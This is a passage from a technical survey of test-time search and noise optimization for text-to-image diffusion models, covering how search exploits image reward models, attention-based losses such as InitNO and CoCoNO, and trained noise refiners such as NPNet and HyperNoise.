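| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
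| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. They explain that the aesthetic predictor often favours highly stylized images that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore favours images that match the text even if they look worse.

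The normal model can account for most of this pattern. In that model, the change in verifier B's score when selecting by verifier A, divided by the change when selecting by B, equals the correlation between the two. This ratio is about −0.2 for the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore and about 0.03 for the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, whichever verifier in the pair is A. A weak negative correlation is therefore enough to explain the fall in CLIPScore, without any extreme errors.

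The aesthetic predictor is a linear function of CLIP's image features, so its score rises along the same direction in feature space for every prompt. Searching for a high score therefore pushes both a portrait and a street scene in that direction, which makes some drift in style likely.

The Gemini judge's score still rose under every verifier, so the selected images were not simply worse. But the judge may share some of the verifiers' biases. Ma and colleagues report that, after 64 search iterations with the combined verifier, the judge's score rose by 7.8 points for originality, 5.4 for emotional resonance and 4.5 for accuracy to the prompt. Visual quality rose by only 0.6, and internal consistency did not change. Originality and emotional resonance, the two most subjective criteria, accounted for almost three-quarters of the total gain.

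#### Does more search make it worse?

*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* shows the same trade-off in Infinity-2B, at several budgets. All these searches used the aesthetic predictor as the verifier:

| Search | Images | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-n | 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
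| Best-of-n | 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Best-of-n | 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Beam search | 390 | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Most of the harm had occurred by 54 images. Beam search then raised the aesthetic score by another half point with no further loss in CLIPScore, and ImageReward returned to its starting level. Stronger search doesn't always do more damage, at least in this range.

#### A reward model that stops discriminating

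Rawal and colleagues tracked ImageReward scores over a 300-second search with the small Wan2.1 model. When ImageReward was the verifier, the selected image's score rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat. With a general vision-language model as the verifier, the ImageReward score rose gradually throughout the search.

The plateau is too abrupt for normally distributed scores. If the best of eight images gains 0.89, the standard deviation should be about 0.63, and the best of 64 should score about 1.8. Rawal and colleagues suggest that search with ImageReward quickly reaches a narrow group of high-scoring images, after which all images get nearly the same score. In their examples, the images selected with ImageReward converged on one style regardless of the prompt, while those selected with other verifiers were more varied and followed the prompt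 more closely.

They present over-optimization as a hypothesis, and the plateau alone doesn't establish it. Once the score stops rising, further exploitation of the verifier can't be increasing it. ImageReward also doesn't always level off so early. On Infinity-2B, best-of-n raised it from 1.41 with 54 images to 1.52 with 390.

### Loopholes in judges and rules

A general vision-language model can check almost any request, but its answer depends on the question. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, use such a model to guide generation. Their method, FMTT, repeatedly predicts the finished image from a partial one and follows the reward's gradient during denoising, so it changes the whole path and not just the starting noise. The reward is

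r = 1 / (1 + exp(−[score for "Yes" − score for "No"]))

where the two scores are the judge's raw outputs for each answer.

Sabour and colleagues found that the question put to the judge must be detailed enough to stop the search from exploiting loopholes. In their main benchmark test, they asked the judge whether the prompt was a correct caption for the image and told it to answer no if the image was not sharp and clear. Without that instruction, a blurry picture of the right objects could earn a full score.

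With this wording, the gains carried over to a separate evaluator. On UniGenBench++, a set of 600 prompts, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored FLUX.1-dev at 61.8% without search, 73.8% with best-of-n and the judge, and up to 75.6% with FMTT. The evaluator is also a vision-language model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the judge.

Search can also exploit rewards written as formulas. In one test, the prompt asked for a miniature forest inside a keyhole on a black background, and the reward measured how black the area outside the keyhole was. A version of FMTT that relied on blurry predictions raised the reward by darkening that area, but it didn't consistently move the whole scene into the keyhole. With sharper predictions, FMTT darkened the area and moved the whole scene inside.

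#### Hard prompts and false positives

False positives matter most when the generator rarely gets a prompt right. If a verifier accepts every correct image and 10% of the wrong ones, 53% of accepted images are correct when the generator succeeds one time in ten, but only 9% are when it succeeds one time in 100. A larger search will find more accepted images for the harder prompt, but about nine in ten will still be wrong. Raising the correct share to 50% would require cutting the verifier's false-positive rate from 10% to 1%.

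If the same model selects and evaluates the images, the evaluation can't detect that model's mistakes. Rawal and colleagues show examples in which such a model accepted flawed images and rejected valid ones. The search then raises the reported score by finding more flawed images that the model accepts.

### Images outside the generator's usual range

Unlike best-of-n, an optimizer that changes the noise freely can reach images that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, including ones that don't look natural. Reward models are trained on ordinary images, so their scores for these images are much less reliable.

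Ye and colleagues tested DNO, the gradient method that optimizes both the starting noise and the noise added later, on SDXL with PickScore as the reward. Across four example images, the average PickScore rose from 22.7 to 24.6 in the first five steps and to 26.0 by step 30, but unnatural noise patterns appeared in textured areas and the images eventually collapsed. Ye and colleagues explain that reward models are very sensitive to fine, high-frequency patterns, so the gradient favors adding these patterns over improving the composition.

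The size of the gain is itself a warning sign. DNO raised PickScore by 3.4 points in 30 steps, while choosing the best of 200 ordinary SDXL images raised it by 2.6 points in the same paper's main experiment. But the evidence of collapse is a handful of pictures chosen for a paper that proposes a competing method. The paper also leaves DNO out of its main comparison because DNO's image quality was unstable, so it doesn't show how often the collapse happens.

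Brightness rewards cause a different kind of failure, in which the verifier makes no error but measures something the user wants only up to a point. Ramesh and Mardani sometimes got plain white images, which have the highest possible brightness. Their method searches the noise at every denoising step, so many small increases in brightness can add up.

Sabour and colleagues tested geometric rules by rewarding images for being close to their own mirror image or to another transformed copy. They report that earlier methods, including ReNO, which optimizes only the starting noise, either broke the rule or produced blurry images. Blur may increase the reward because smoothing away detail makes an image and its mirror image more alike pixel by pixel.

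Leaving the usual range can help when a prompt asks for an image that the generator almost never makes, such as a bicycle with square wheels or a clock showing exactly 4:45. FMTT produced convincing examples of both, while the generator alone failed. A method that can reach these images can also reach the images that the verifier misjudges most, so the quality of the verifier matters more than it does for best-of-n.

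### Matching the verifier to the task

The most direct remedy is a verifier that measures what the user wants. The study of Infinity-2B tested five options on T2I-CompBench++, each choosing the best of 195 images:

| Verifier | Spatial | Counting | Complex | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
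| CLIPScore | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| ImageReward | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| These three, by average rank | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With the aesthetic predictor, 195 attempts improved no category and lowered the scores for colour, texture and spatial relations. ImageReward was best for colour, shape and texture, but it has an advantage there because it and the benchmark's scorer both use BLIP. It gained almost nothing on spatial relations, while LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check prompts, gained 0.10. The spatial result is more convincing because the benchmark scores that category with a separate detector.

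LLaVA-OneVision took 500 milliseconds to score an image and ImageReward took 25, while generating the image took about 800. Generating and scoring 195 candidates with ImageReward therefore takes as long as generating and scoring about 124 with LLaVA-OneVision. Best-of-n loses little from having that many fewer candidates, so the better verifier is probably worth its extra time for spatial prompts.

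More varied candidates help only if the verifier can score them accurately. When the researchers doubled Infinity's sampling temperature to make its outputs more varied, beam search with ImageReward improved from 0.62 to 0.64 on counting but fell from 0.30 to 0.29 on spatial relations. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the researchers suggest that the extra variety included more wrong layouts that ImageReward couldn't detect.

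A verifier that works well for one generator can also work less well for another. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues got good results with a score that uses neither class labels nor human ratings. The score measures how similar the image features of a nearly finished prediction are to those of the final image, and this similarity correlates strongly with a classifier's confidence. It was less effective for text-to-image generation, which Ma and colleagues think is likely because the score ignores the prompt and because large text-to-image models may behave differently during sampling.

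### Combining verifiers

Averaging several verifiers can cancel some of their errors. If three verifiers each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.71. Using this average to pick the best of 64 images then improves quality by 1.66 standard deviations, compared with 1.17 for a single verifier. Real verifiers often share training data or a CLIP backbone, so their errors overlap and the gain is smaller.

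Averaging ranks, as Ma and colleagues do, also limits the effect of one extreme error. Among 96 candidates, an image that one verifier ranks first and the other two rank 48th has an average rank of about 32. An image that all three rank 20th beats it, however high a raw score the first verifier gave its top image.

The combined verifier had the highest Gemini score on DrawBench, where both looks and accuracy count. On T2I-CompBench, ImageReward alone outscored the combined verifier in all six categories on FLUX. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which had lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58 when used alone. An unweighted average gives a verifier irrelevant to the task the same weight as a useful one.

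Using verifiers in sequence may work better. In another test on Infinity-2B, LLaVA-OneVision first checked which images matched the prompt, and ImageReward broke the ties. The combination scored 0.84 for colour and 0.35 for spatial relations, about as good as the better of the two verifiers in each category.

### Held-out metrics

A held-out metric can reveal exploitation, but it doesn't prevent it. Rawal and colleagues measured how much search improved each metric with different verifiers. The gains were largest when the same model selected and evaluated the images: 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. Using general vision-language models as verifiers improved all the metrics by 6–14%.

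The figure of 270% exaggerates the difference because ImageReward has no natural zero and the starting score, 0.331, happened to be close to zero. If every score were one point higher, the same improvement would be 67%. Comparing gains in ImageReward points is fairer. Selecting with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score by 0.89, while selecting with HPSv3 raised it by about 0.32 and selecting with VQAScore by about 0.26. Roughly a third of the gain therefore appears when a different verifier is used for selection. The rest may include both exploitation and real improvements in qualities that the other verifiers don't measure.

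Held-out metrics can also change which method looks best. Sabour and colleagues compared search methods on GenEval, using the same generator and the same four reward models. Best-of-n scored 0.73 with 128 NFE, ReNO scored 0.71 with 1,280, and FMTT scored 0.79 with 1,400. However, the generator took four steps, and ReNO works best with one step.

### Local search and early stopping

Ma and colleagues proposed local search partly as a remedy. It preserved more variety on ImageNet but offered little protection on DrawBench. With the aesthetic predictor as the verifier, CLIPScore there was 0.71 without search, 0.69 for best-of-n, 0.69 for zero-order search, and 0.70 for search over paths.

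A search that stays in one neighbourhood may also miss good images. Rawal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the variety of a method's candidates and its final GenAI-Bench score, across five methods and three generators. The guided searches had less variety and lower scores. Part of this correlation may reflect how many candidates each method could generate in the time allowed.

Stopping early limits exploitation only if image quality peaks and then falls as the search continues. In the model with a 1% flaw, stopping at 22 images gives better results than continuing to 64. But for FLUX with the combined verifier, the Gemini score kept rising, from 85.17 after 4 search iterations to 86.42 after 16 and 88.08 after 64. On Infinity-2B, stopping an aesthetic search at 54 images instead of 390 would have raised CLIPScore by only 0.01.

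The case for stopping early is stronger for gradient methods. In the DNO examples, the first five steps produced more than half of the total gain in PickScore, and the visible damage grew with further steps. Similarly, ReNO's held-out scores rose in short runs but could fall in much longer ones, although the longer runs also used fewer rewards.

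## Attention-based losses for compositional prompts

Several methods score a starting noise using the generator's own attention maps instead of an external verifier. The maps are available after the first network pass, so a method can detect that an object will probably be missing without finishing the image. The gradient is also computed through only that one pass, even if the generator takes 50 steps.

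### Cross-attention and self-attention

Stable Diffusion's network holds a feature vector for each location on a coarse grid. An attention layer compares each location with a set of other items and turns the similarities into weights:

A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)

Q contains one vector per image location, K contains one per item, and d is the length of each vector. The softmax makes the weights at each location add up to 1.

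In cross-attention, the items are the words of the prompt. The weights for "cat" at all locations form a map of where the network responds to that word. In self-attention, the items are the image locations, so each location has its own map of the locations most closely linked to it, which are often the rest of the same object. Most methods average the maps from all layers with a 16×16 grid, where each location covers 32×32 pixels of a 512×512 image.

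Two common failures are visible in these maps. An object tends to be missing when no location responds strongly to its word. Two objects tend to merge, e.g. into a cat with rabbit ears, when the self-attention maps at their strongest locations overlap. A third failure, putting a colour on the wrong object, is not as simple to detect from the maps.

### Attend-and-Excite

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, introduced the loss that later methods build on. If Aₛ is the cross-attention map of subject word s, the loss is

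L = max over s of (1 − max Aₛ)

The inner maximum is the word's peak attention anywhere in the picture, and the outer maximum selects the most neglected word. The method smooths each map before taking the peak, because a single strong location may be just a patch that resembles part of an animal.

At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, Attend-and-Excite moves the latent slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. At three of those steps, it repeats the update until the weakest word's peak attention reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The loss has no term for colours, but colours improved too. Chefer and colleagues explain that in "a blue cat", the text encoder has already mixed information about "blue" into the vector for "cat", so strengthening "cat" also strengthens its colour.

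Attend-and-Excite was tested on 276 prompts with two subjects each, such as "a cat and a dog" or "a frog and a pink bench". In a user study, 65 people chose among the results of four methods. They chose Attend-and-Excite 91% of the time for pairs of animals and about 77% of the time for the other two groups of prompts. However, best-of-4 selection did better than Attend-and-Excite in tests by Karthik and colleagues.

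### InitNO

In *InitNO*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) moved the optimization from the denoising steps to the starting noise. They argue that updates during denoising are hard to tune because small ones don't fix the fault and large ones push the latent outside the range the network can handle. The distribution of the starting noise is known exactly, so a penalty can keep the optimized noise close to it.

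InitNO computes two scores from the first denoising step. The response score is the Attend-and-Excite loss, and it must be below 0.2, so every subject word needs a peak above 0.8. For the conflict score, the method finds the peak location of each subject word and takes the self-attention map at that location. For two subjects with maps Aᵢ and Aⱼ, the score is

f = Σ min(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) / Σ (Aᵢ + Aⱼ)

where the sums run over all locations. With more than two subjects, InitNO averages f over the pairs. Each map sums to 1, so f is half the share of weight that the two maps have in common. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the limit of 0.3 allows the maps to share up to 60% of their weight.

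#### Updating the noise

InitNO writes the noise as μ + σ·z, where z is the original Gaussian draw, and optimizes μ and σ, which start at 0 and 1. The total loss is

response score + conflict score + 500 · KL

For each entry, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard normal distribution is

KL = ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The published formula doesn't specify whether the penalty is a sum or an average over the entries. An average is more plausible, because a sum would be hundreds of times larger than the attention scores after a single update.

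This penalty mainly measures how far the noise has moved from its original draw, not how typical it is. A fresh Gaussian draw would be good noise, but moving z there by changing μ would incur a penalty of about 500. Because the attention scores can fall by at most 1.5 in total, shifting the means is worthwhile only up to about 0.08 per entry. That is a distance of about 10, compared with about 181 between two independent draws.

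Optimization may therefore be unable to reach an acceptable noise from a bad starting one, which helps explain why InitNO needs restarts. If the noise fails either test after 50 updates, the method draws a new one and tries again, for up to five rounds. If every round fails, it uses the stored noise with the lowest sum of the two scores.

#### One prompt from maps to update

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation for "a cat and a dog", with "cat" and "dog" as the subject words:

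1. In the first network pass, the peak attention is 0.90 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog". The response score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, which is too high.
2. The self-attention maps at the two peaks share 80% of their weight. The conflict score is 0.40, also too high, and the picture would probably show one animal with features of both.
3. The loss is 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10. The penalty is still zero because μ = 0 and σ = 1.
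4. The gradient of the response score depends only on "dog", the weaker word, while the gradient of the conflict score separates the two maps. The first update changes each entry of μ and σ by about 0.01, which adds a penalty of about 0.075.
5. The network runs again on the new noise. After 20 updates, the peaks are 0.88 and 0.83, and the maps share 50% of their weight. The scores are now 0.17 and 0.25, so InitNO accepts the noise and generates the image.

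#### Results

In a user study on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12 volunteers answered 20 questions each and chose InitNO's image 63% of the time, compared with 14% for Attend-and-Excite and 4% for plain Stable Diffusion. The published algorithm can generate the final image with either plain Stable Diffusion or Attend-and-Excite. Guo and colleagues don't state which they used for these results, so some of the gain could come from Attend-and-Excite's updates during denoising. InitNO took 18.9 seconds per image on average, compared with 8.3 seconds without optimization.

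A later test found the opposite. Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, ran InitNO on the same generator, and it scored below random seeds on all four metrics and all three prompt sets. On InitNO's own prompts, the average ImageReward score was 0.06 for random seeds, −0.21 for InitNO and 0.13 for Attend-and-Excite. They allowed only 10 updates per round instead of 50, but too few updates would more easily explain a lack of improvement than worse scores, so the optimization may have damaged some of the noises.

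### CoCoNO

*CoCoNO* (Sundaram, Pal et al., 2024) shows images that still have the wrong content after optimization with InitNO. In one, "wolf" and "bear" both have strong attention peaks, but the peaks fall within a single self-attention region, and only one animal appears. In another, the self-attention maps for a turtle and a dolphin don't overlap, but attention to "turtle" spills onto the dolphin, which gets a turtle-like texture.

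CoCoNO therefore compares the two kinds of map directly. It divides the self-attention map into separate regions and assigns one region to each subject word, choosing the pairing with the greatest total overlap. One loss raises the overlap between the worst-matched word and its region. The other lowers the overlap between each word and the regions of the other subjects. The rest of the method, including the penalty and the restarts, follows InitNO.

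If there are fewer regions than subjects, CoCoNO represents each missing region by an array of zeros, which keeps the first loss at its maximum of 1. Taken literally, the formula then provides no gradient, because an array of zeros doesn't depend on the noise. Creating the missing region would depend on the second loss or on a restart.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, average image–text similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.71 with the first loss and to 0.76 with both. In a user study comparing four methods, people chose CoCoNO's images 72.6% of the time and InitNO's 11.4%. When Sundaram and colleagues used a separate object detector and segmentation model to look for each subject, CoCoNO's images had the most distinct objects and the least overlap between them. Generation took 17.2 seconds instead of 7.7.

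### Comparison with reward-based optimization

Kasaei and colleagues list attention-based and reward-based methods side by side on T2I-CompBench++. The mean covers all eight categories of the benchmark.

| Generator and method | Colour | Shape | Texture | 2D spatial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.134 | 0.373 |
| + Attend-and-Excite | 0.640 | 0.452 | 0.596 | 0.146 | 0.407 |
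| + InitNO | 0.704 | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.203 | 0.426 |
| SD-Turbo | 0.525 | 0.443 | 0.489 | 0.188 | 0.387 |
| + ReNO | 0.780 | 0.620 | 0.750 | 0.220 | 0.515 |

ReNO raised the mean by 0.13 and InitNO by 0.05. The gap was largest for shape and texture, which InitNO's loss doesn't address. For colour, InitNO gained 0.20 and ReNO 0.26. For spatial relations, InitNO gained 0.07, about twice as much as ReNO.

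This comparison is rough because the generators differ. ReNO's gains may also be overstated, since ImageReward overlaps with the benchmark's scorer and the SD-Turbo baseline in this study is low. Attend-and-Excite's mean is unreliable because three of its eight scores match another method's to four decimal places, probably through a copying error. None of those three scores are in the four category columns above.

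In the same study, simply choosing among several SD-Turbo images with the method of Karthik and colleagues raised the mean by 0.055, about as much as InitNO did.

### What the losses miss

These losses need a list of the prompt's subject words, which researchers in these studies either wrote by hand or had a language model extract. The losses then treat the prompt as a list of objects, so a single coin can satisfy the response score for "four coins". Similarly, "a cat on a dog" has the same subject words as "a dog on a cat", and Chefer and colleagues and Sundaram and colleagues both name relations between subjects as a limitation.

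High attention also doesn't guarantee that the object appears. When Stable Diffusion was prompted for a cat and a frog but left out the frog, the attention map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant areas. An optimizer can raise the peak attention in such an area without adding a frog, much as it can exploit a reward model's errors. Smoothing the maps removes isolated peaks but not broad patches of misplaced attention.

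### Diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and other diffusion transformers don't have separate cross-attention layers. They put words and image patches into one sequence, and every item can attend to every other. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) divides the attention matrix into four parts, according to whether words or patches attend to words or patches. The weights from patches to words correspond to cross-attention, and those between patches to self-attention.

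InitNO's thresholds don't carry over directly to models in which each patch divides its attention between all the words and all the other patches. Researchers also have to choose which of the network's many blocks to use. According to *Harnessing Intrinsic Subject-Aware Attention for Controllable Multi-Subject Video Generation* (2026), they have rarely established which blocks locate several subjects most reliably.

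Zhang and colleagues use attention in these generators to select seeds, not to optimize a noise. Their method, ABSS, works as follows:

1. A language model picks up to three main subject words from the prompt.
2. The generator runs 10 seeds for 10 of 50 steps.
3. ABSS averages the attention to the subject words over the whole image.
4. The three seeds with the highest averages continue to the end.

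In transformers, ABSS uses a single middle block, such as the 12th in FLUX.1, because this worked better than combining several. The method takes about 71 NFE per finished image, compared with 50 for a random seed. The table shows average ImageReward scores on two prompt sets.

| Generator | DrawBench, random | DrawBench, ABSS | InitNO prompts, random | InitNO prompts, ABSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
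| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.75 | 1.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.59 | 1.65 |

The last three generators are transformers, and they gained less than Stable Diffusion 2.1. On FLUX, attention only weakly predicted the final score. When Ma and colleagues used ImageReward to choose the best of 96 FLUX images on DrawBench, the score rose by 0.61. If scores are normally distributed, using ImageReward to pick the top three of ten would therefore add about 0.26, while ABSS added 0.02. That selection would require generating all ten images in full, or 167 NFE per image kept.

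ABSS tolerates some errors in the list of subject words. When the researchers corrupted half the labels on FLUX, ABSS kept about 40% of its gain in HPSv2 score.

*Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* does not use attention maps, so it works with both diffusion and flow models and needs no list of subjects. It runs the network on the starting noise with and without the prompt, and subtracts the difference between the two predictions from the noise. It limits the size of this change, adds a little random noise, rescales the result to the typical length of a Gaussian sample, and repeats. The method needs no backpropagation and is reported to run four times as fast as InitNO with a third of the memory. However, it uses one update direction for the whole prompt and does not check whether each subject has a place in the image.

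## Networks that predict better starting noise

A noise refiner is a network that learns during training to produce good starting noise, so each new image needs only one extra pass. The network can learn from examples of better noise, images made with a more compute-intensive procedure, or a reward model's scores.

### Learning from pairs of noises

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Golden Noise for Diffusion Models*, trained a network called NPNet on 100,000 pairs of noises for SDXL. They made the pairs as follows:

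1. Draw a random noise and take one denoising step with strong guidance (w = 5.5).
2. Undo the step by inversion with weak guidance (w = 1). Because the two strengths differ, this gives a new noise instead of the original.
3. Generate an image from each of the two noises.
4. Keep the pair if HPSv2 scores the image from the new noise higher.

In their tests, the filter in step 4 removed about 24% of the pairs.

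Zhou and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the new noise is

ε′ ≈ ε − k · (5.5 − 1) · [ε̂(with prompt) − ε̂(without prompt)]

where k is a positive number that depends on the noise schedule. The bracket is the difference that guidance amplifies at every denoising step, so this procedure puts some of the prompt's influence into the noise before generation starts. With equal guidance strengths, the noise would hardly change. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* makes a similar change at generation time without training a network.

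NPNet has two branches. One treats the noise as a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits it into directions (singular vectors) and their strengths (singular values). The two noises in a pair had very similar directions, so this branch keeps the directions and predicts new strengths. The other branch passes the noise and the prompt's text embedding through a small vision transformer to predict the remaining difference. Training minimizes the squared error between NPNet's output and the better noise in the pair.

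#### Small gains at low cost

NPNet increased the time to generate a 50-step SDXL image from 11.69 to 12.10 seconds, or 3.5%, and used about 500 MB of memory. The table shows average ImageReward scores for three sets of prompts. HPD is the test set that accompanies HPSv2.

| Prompts | Random noise | Steps 1 and 2 without a network | NPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (100) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
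| DrawBench (200) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| HPD (100) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The middle column shows the results of applying steps 1 and 2 directly to each noise. This takes two extra guided steps, about 4% of a 50-step run, so NPNet saves almost no time over the procedure it imitates. NPNet's advantage seems to come from the filter. When trained on unfiltered pairs, it scored 0.63 on Pick-a-Pic, the same as the procedure without a network.

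The gains are small compared with the variation between seeds. On the same 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, random noise scored 0.58, 0.67, 0.78 and 0.79 with seeds from four ranges, and NPNet improved these scores by 0.07, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.11. The effect is probably real, since it was positive every time, but 100 prompts are too few to measure its size well. NPNet was trained only on seeds from 0 to 1,024, and three of the four test ranges lay outside those seeds, so the network had not just memorized particular noises.

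Much of the gain may not depend on the prompt. Without the text embedding, NPNet still scored 0.62 on ImageReward, keeping more than half of the full gain, and its HPSv2 score did not fall. Zhou and colleagues also applied the SDXL version to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the text embedding removed, and ImageReward rose from −1.23 to −0.96. NPNet may partly correct general faults in random noise, such as an unsuitable overall brightness, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

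On GenEval, SDXL's score rose from 51.6% to 53.5%. Position accuracy improved from 8% to 13%, while colour accuracy fell from 85% to 83%. The percentages are consistent with one image for each of the 553 prompts, in which case each overall score has a standard error of about 2 points and the gain could be chance. In Guimarães and Perona's tests, choosing the best of four SDXL images raised the GenEval score by 10 points but took four times the compute.

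### Noise that replaces guidance

Guidance doubles the number of network evaluations. NoiseRefine, the method in *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance*, aims to save time by replacing guidance with a single correction to the starting noise.

The researchers first considered learning from pairs of noises. They could generate a guided picture, invert it without guidance, and train the refiner to predict the resulting noise. But inversion is inexact, and a network trained this way would learn its errors too. They therefore compare pictures instead of noises:

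1. Generate a picture from a random noise with guidance. This is the target.
2. Pass the same noise and prompt through the refiner.
3. Generate a picture from the refined noise without guidance.
4. Change the refiner's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two pictures.

To get good targets, the researchers combined classifier-free guidance with perturbed-attention guidance, which steers the generator away from a deliberately damaged version of its own prediction. They varied the strength of both at random and used an aesthetic predictor to remove weaker pictures. In an ablation with 80,000 prompts, this filter kept about a quarter of the pictures and improved FID from 15.27 to 13.55. The final refiner needed only about 50,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a picture made by the generator itself.

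#### Avoiding a long backward pass

Step 4 seems to need a gradient through the whole denoising process, which would be slow and take a lot of memory. The researchers avoid most of that cost with an approximation called multistep score distillation. A DDIM step is a weighted sum of the current latent and the network's noise prediction:

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ · xₜ + bₜ · ε̂(xₜ)

The method treats ε̂(xₜ) as a constant during the backward pass. Each step then multiplies the gradient by aₜ, and the gradient with respect to the refined noise is

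2 · (a₁ · a₂ · … · a_N) · (x̂₀ − x_target)

where x̂₀ is the latent of the unguided picture. The gradient therefore points straight along the difference between the two pictures. If the target has a dark floor where the unguided picture has none, training darkens the same area of the noise. This helps explain why the refiner changes mostly low frequencies and why the changes look like a faint layout.

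The approximation ignores how a change in the noise affects later predictions. The researchers argue that, under a further assumption, it is still close to a multiple of the full gradient. In their example, it converged faster and gave sharper pictures than the full gradient.

#### Quality and speed

The main test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 30,000 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

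| Starting noise | Guidance | FID | Inception Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 42.71 | 20.86 | 1.36 s |
| Refined | No | 11.39 | 35.73 | 1.50 s |
| Random | Yes | 13.38 | 37.64 | 2.59 s |

Generating images with refined noise took 42% less time than with guidance and gave a better FID. MS-COCO somewhat favours the refiner because some of the refiner's training prompts came from that collection. On DrawBench, the average ImageReward score was −1.40 without guidance, −0.29 with refined noise and −0.02 with guidance, so the refiner achieved about 80% of the gain from guidance. It achieved about the same share on HPD and Pick-a-Pic.

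In a user study, 45 people compared 30 pairs of images. They preferred refined noise to guidance in 54% of comparisons for image quality and 52% for prompt adherence. These results and the lower automatic scores suggest that the two are about equally good. Generators that already run without a separate guidance pass have less to gain from refined noise.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning the generator for the same task, but training converged more slowly and often became unstable. They concluded that it is easier to learn the effect of guidance by changing the input.

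### Training a network on the reward

HyperNoise, which Eyring and colleagues introduce in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trains a refiner to raise the same combination of four rewards that ReNO optimizes separately for each image. The training doesn't need pairs of noises or target pictures.

#### From the tilted distribution to a loss

The ideal refiner would produce noise from the tilted noise distribution:

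p₀∗(ε) = p₀(ε) · exp(r(G(ε, prompt))) / Z

Here p₀ is the Gaussian density and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Eyring and colleagues prove that p₀∗ has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the Gaussian among all noise distributions that produce the tilted image distribution.

The refiner adds a correction f to the noise, so its output is ε + f(ε). If q is the distribution of these outputs, training should minimize the divergence of q from p₀∗. Inserting the definition of p₀∗ gives

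KL(q ‖ p₀∗) = KL(q ‖ p₀) − average reward + log Z

Since log Z doesn't depend on the refiner, training has to balance only the reward against the departure from Gaussian noise.

That departure is hard to compute directly, because a network can stretch or squeeze the noise space in complicated ways. The derivation has three steps:

1. If J is the matrix of derivatives of f, the density at ε + f(ε) is p₀(ε) divided by |det(I + J)|, which measures how much the refiner stretches the space around ε.
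2. Inserting the Gaussian formula gives KL(q ‖ p₀) = E[ε · f(ε) + ½‖f(ε)‖² − log|det(I + J)|], where E is the average over random noises.
3. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, states that the average of ε · f(ε) equals the average of tr(J), the sum of the diagonal entries of J.

The result is

KL(q ‖ p₀) = E[½‖f(ε)‖² + tr(J) − log|det(I + J)|]

The last two terms almost cancel when J is small. HyperNoise drops them and trains on

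loss = ½‖f(ε)‖² − r(G(ε + f(ε), prompt))

#### How accurate is the approximation?

Eyring and colleagues bound the size of the dropped terms by

d · (−log(1 − L) − L)

where d is the number of entries in the noise and L is the Lipschitz constant of f, which limits how much the correction can change when the noise changes by one unit. The bound requires L to be below 1. It grows with d, so even a small L can allow a large error. For the 16,384 numbers of SD-Turbo's starting noise, the bound is about 88 at L = 0.1 and falls below 1 only at about L = 0.011. By comparison, the divergence for best-of-50 is at most 2.9. The researchers don't enforce any limit on L during training. They rely on starting from f = 0 and on the penalty to keep the corrections small.

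Two simple refiners show how the approximation can fail in either direction:

- If the refiner shrinks every noise by 10%, the penalty is about 82, but the true divergence is about 170. The dropped terms reach the bound of 88.
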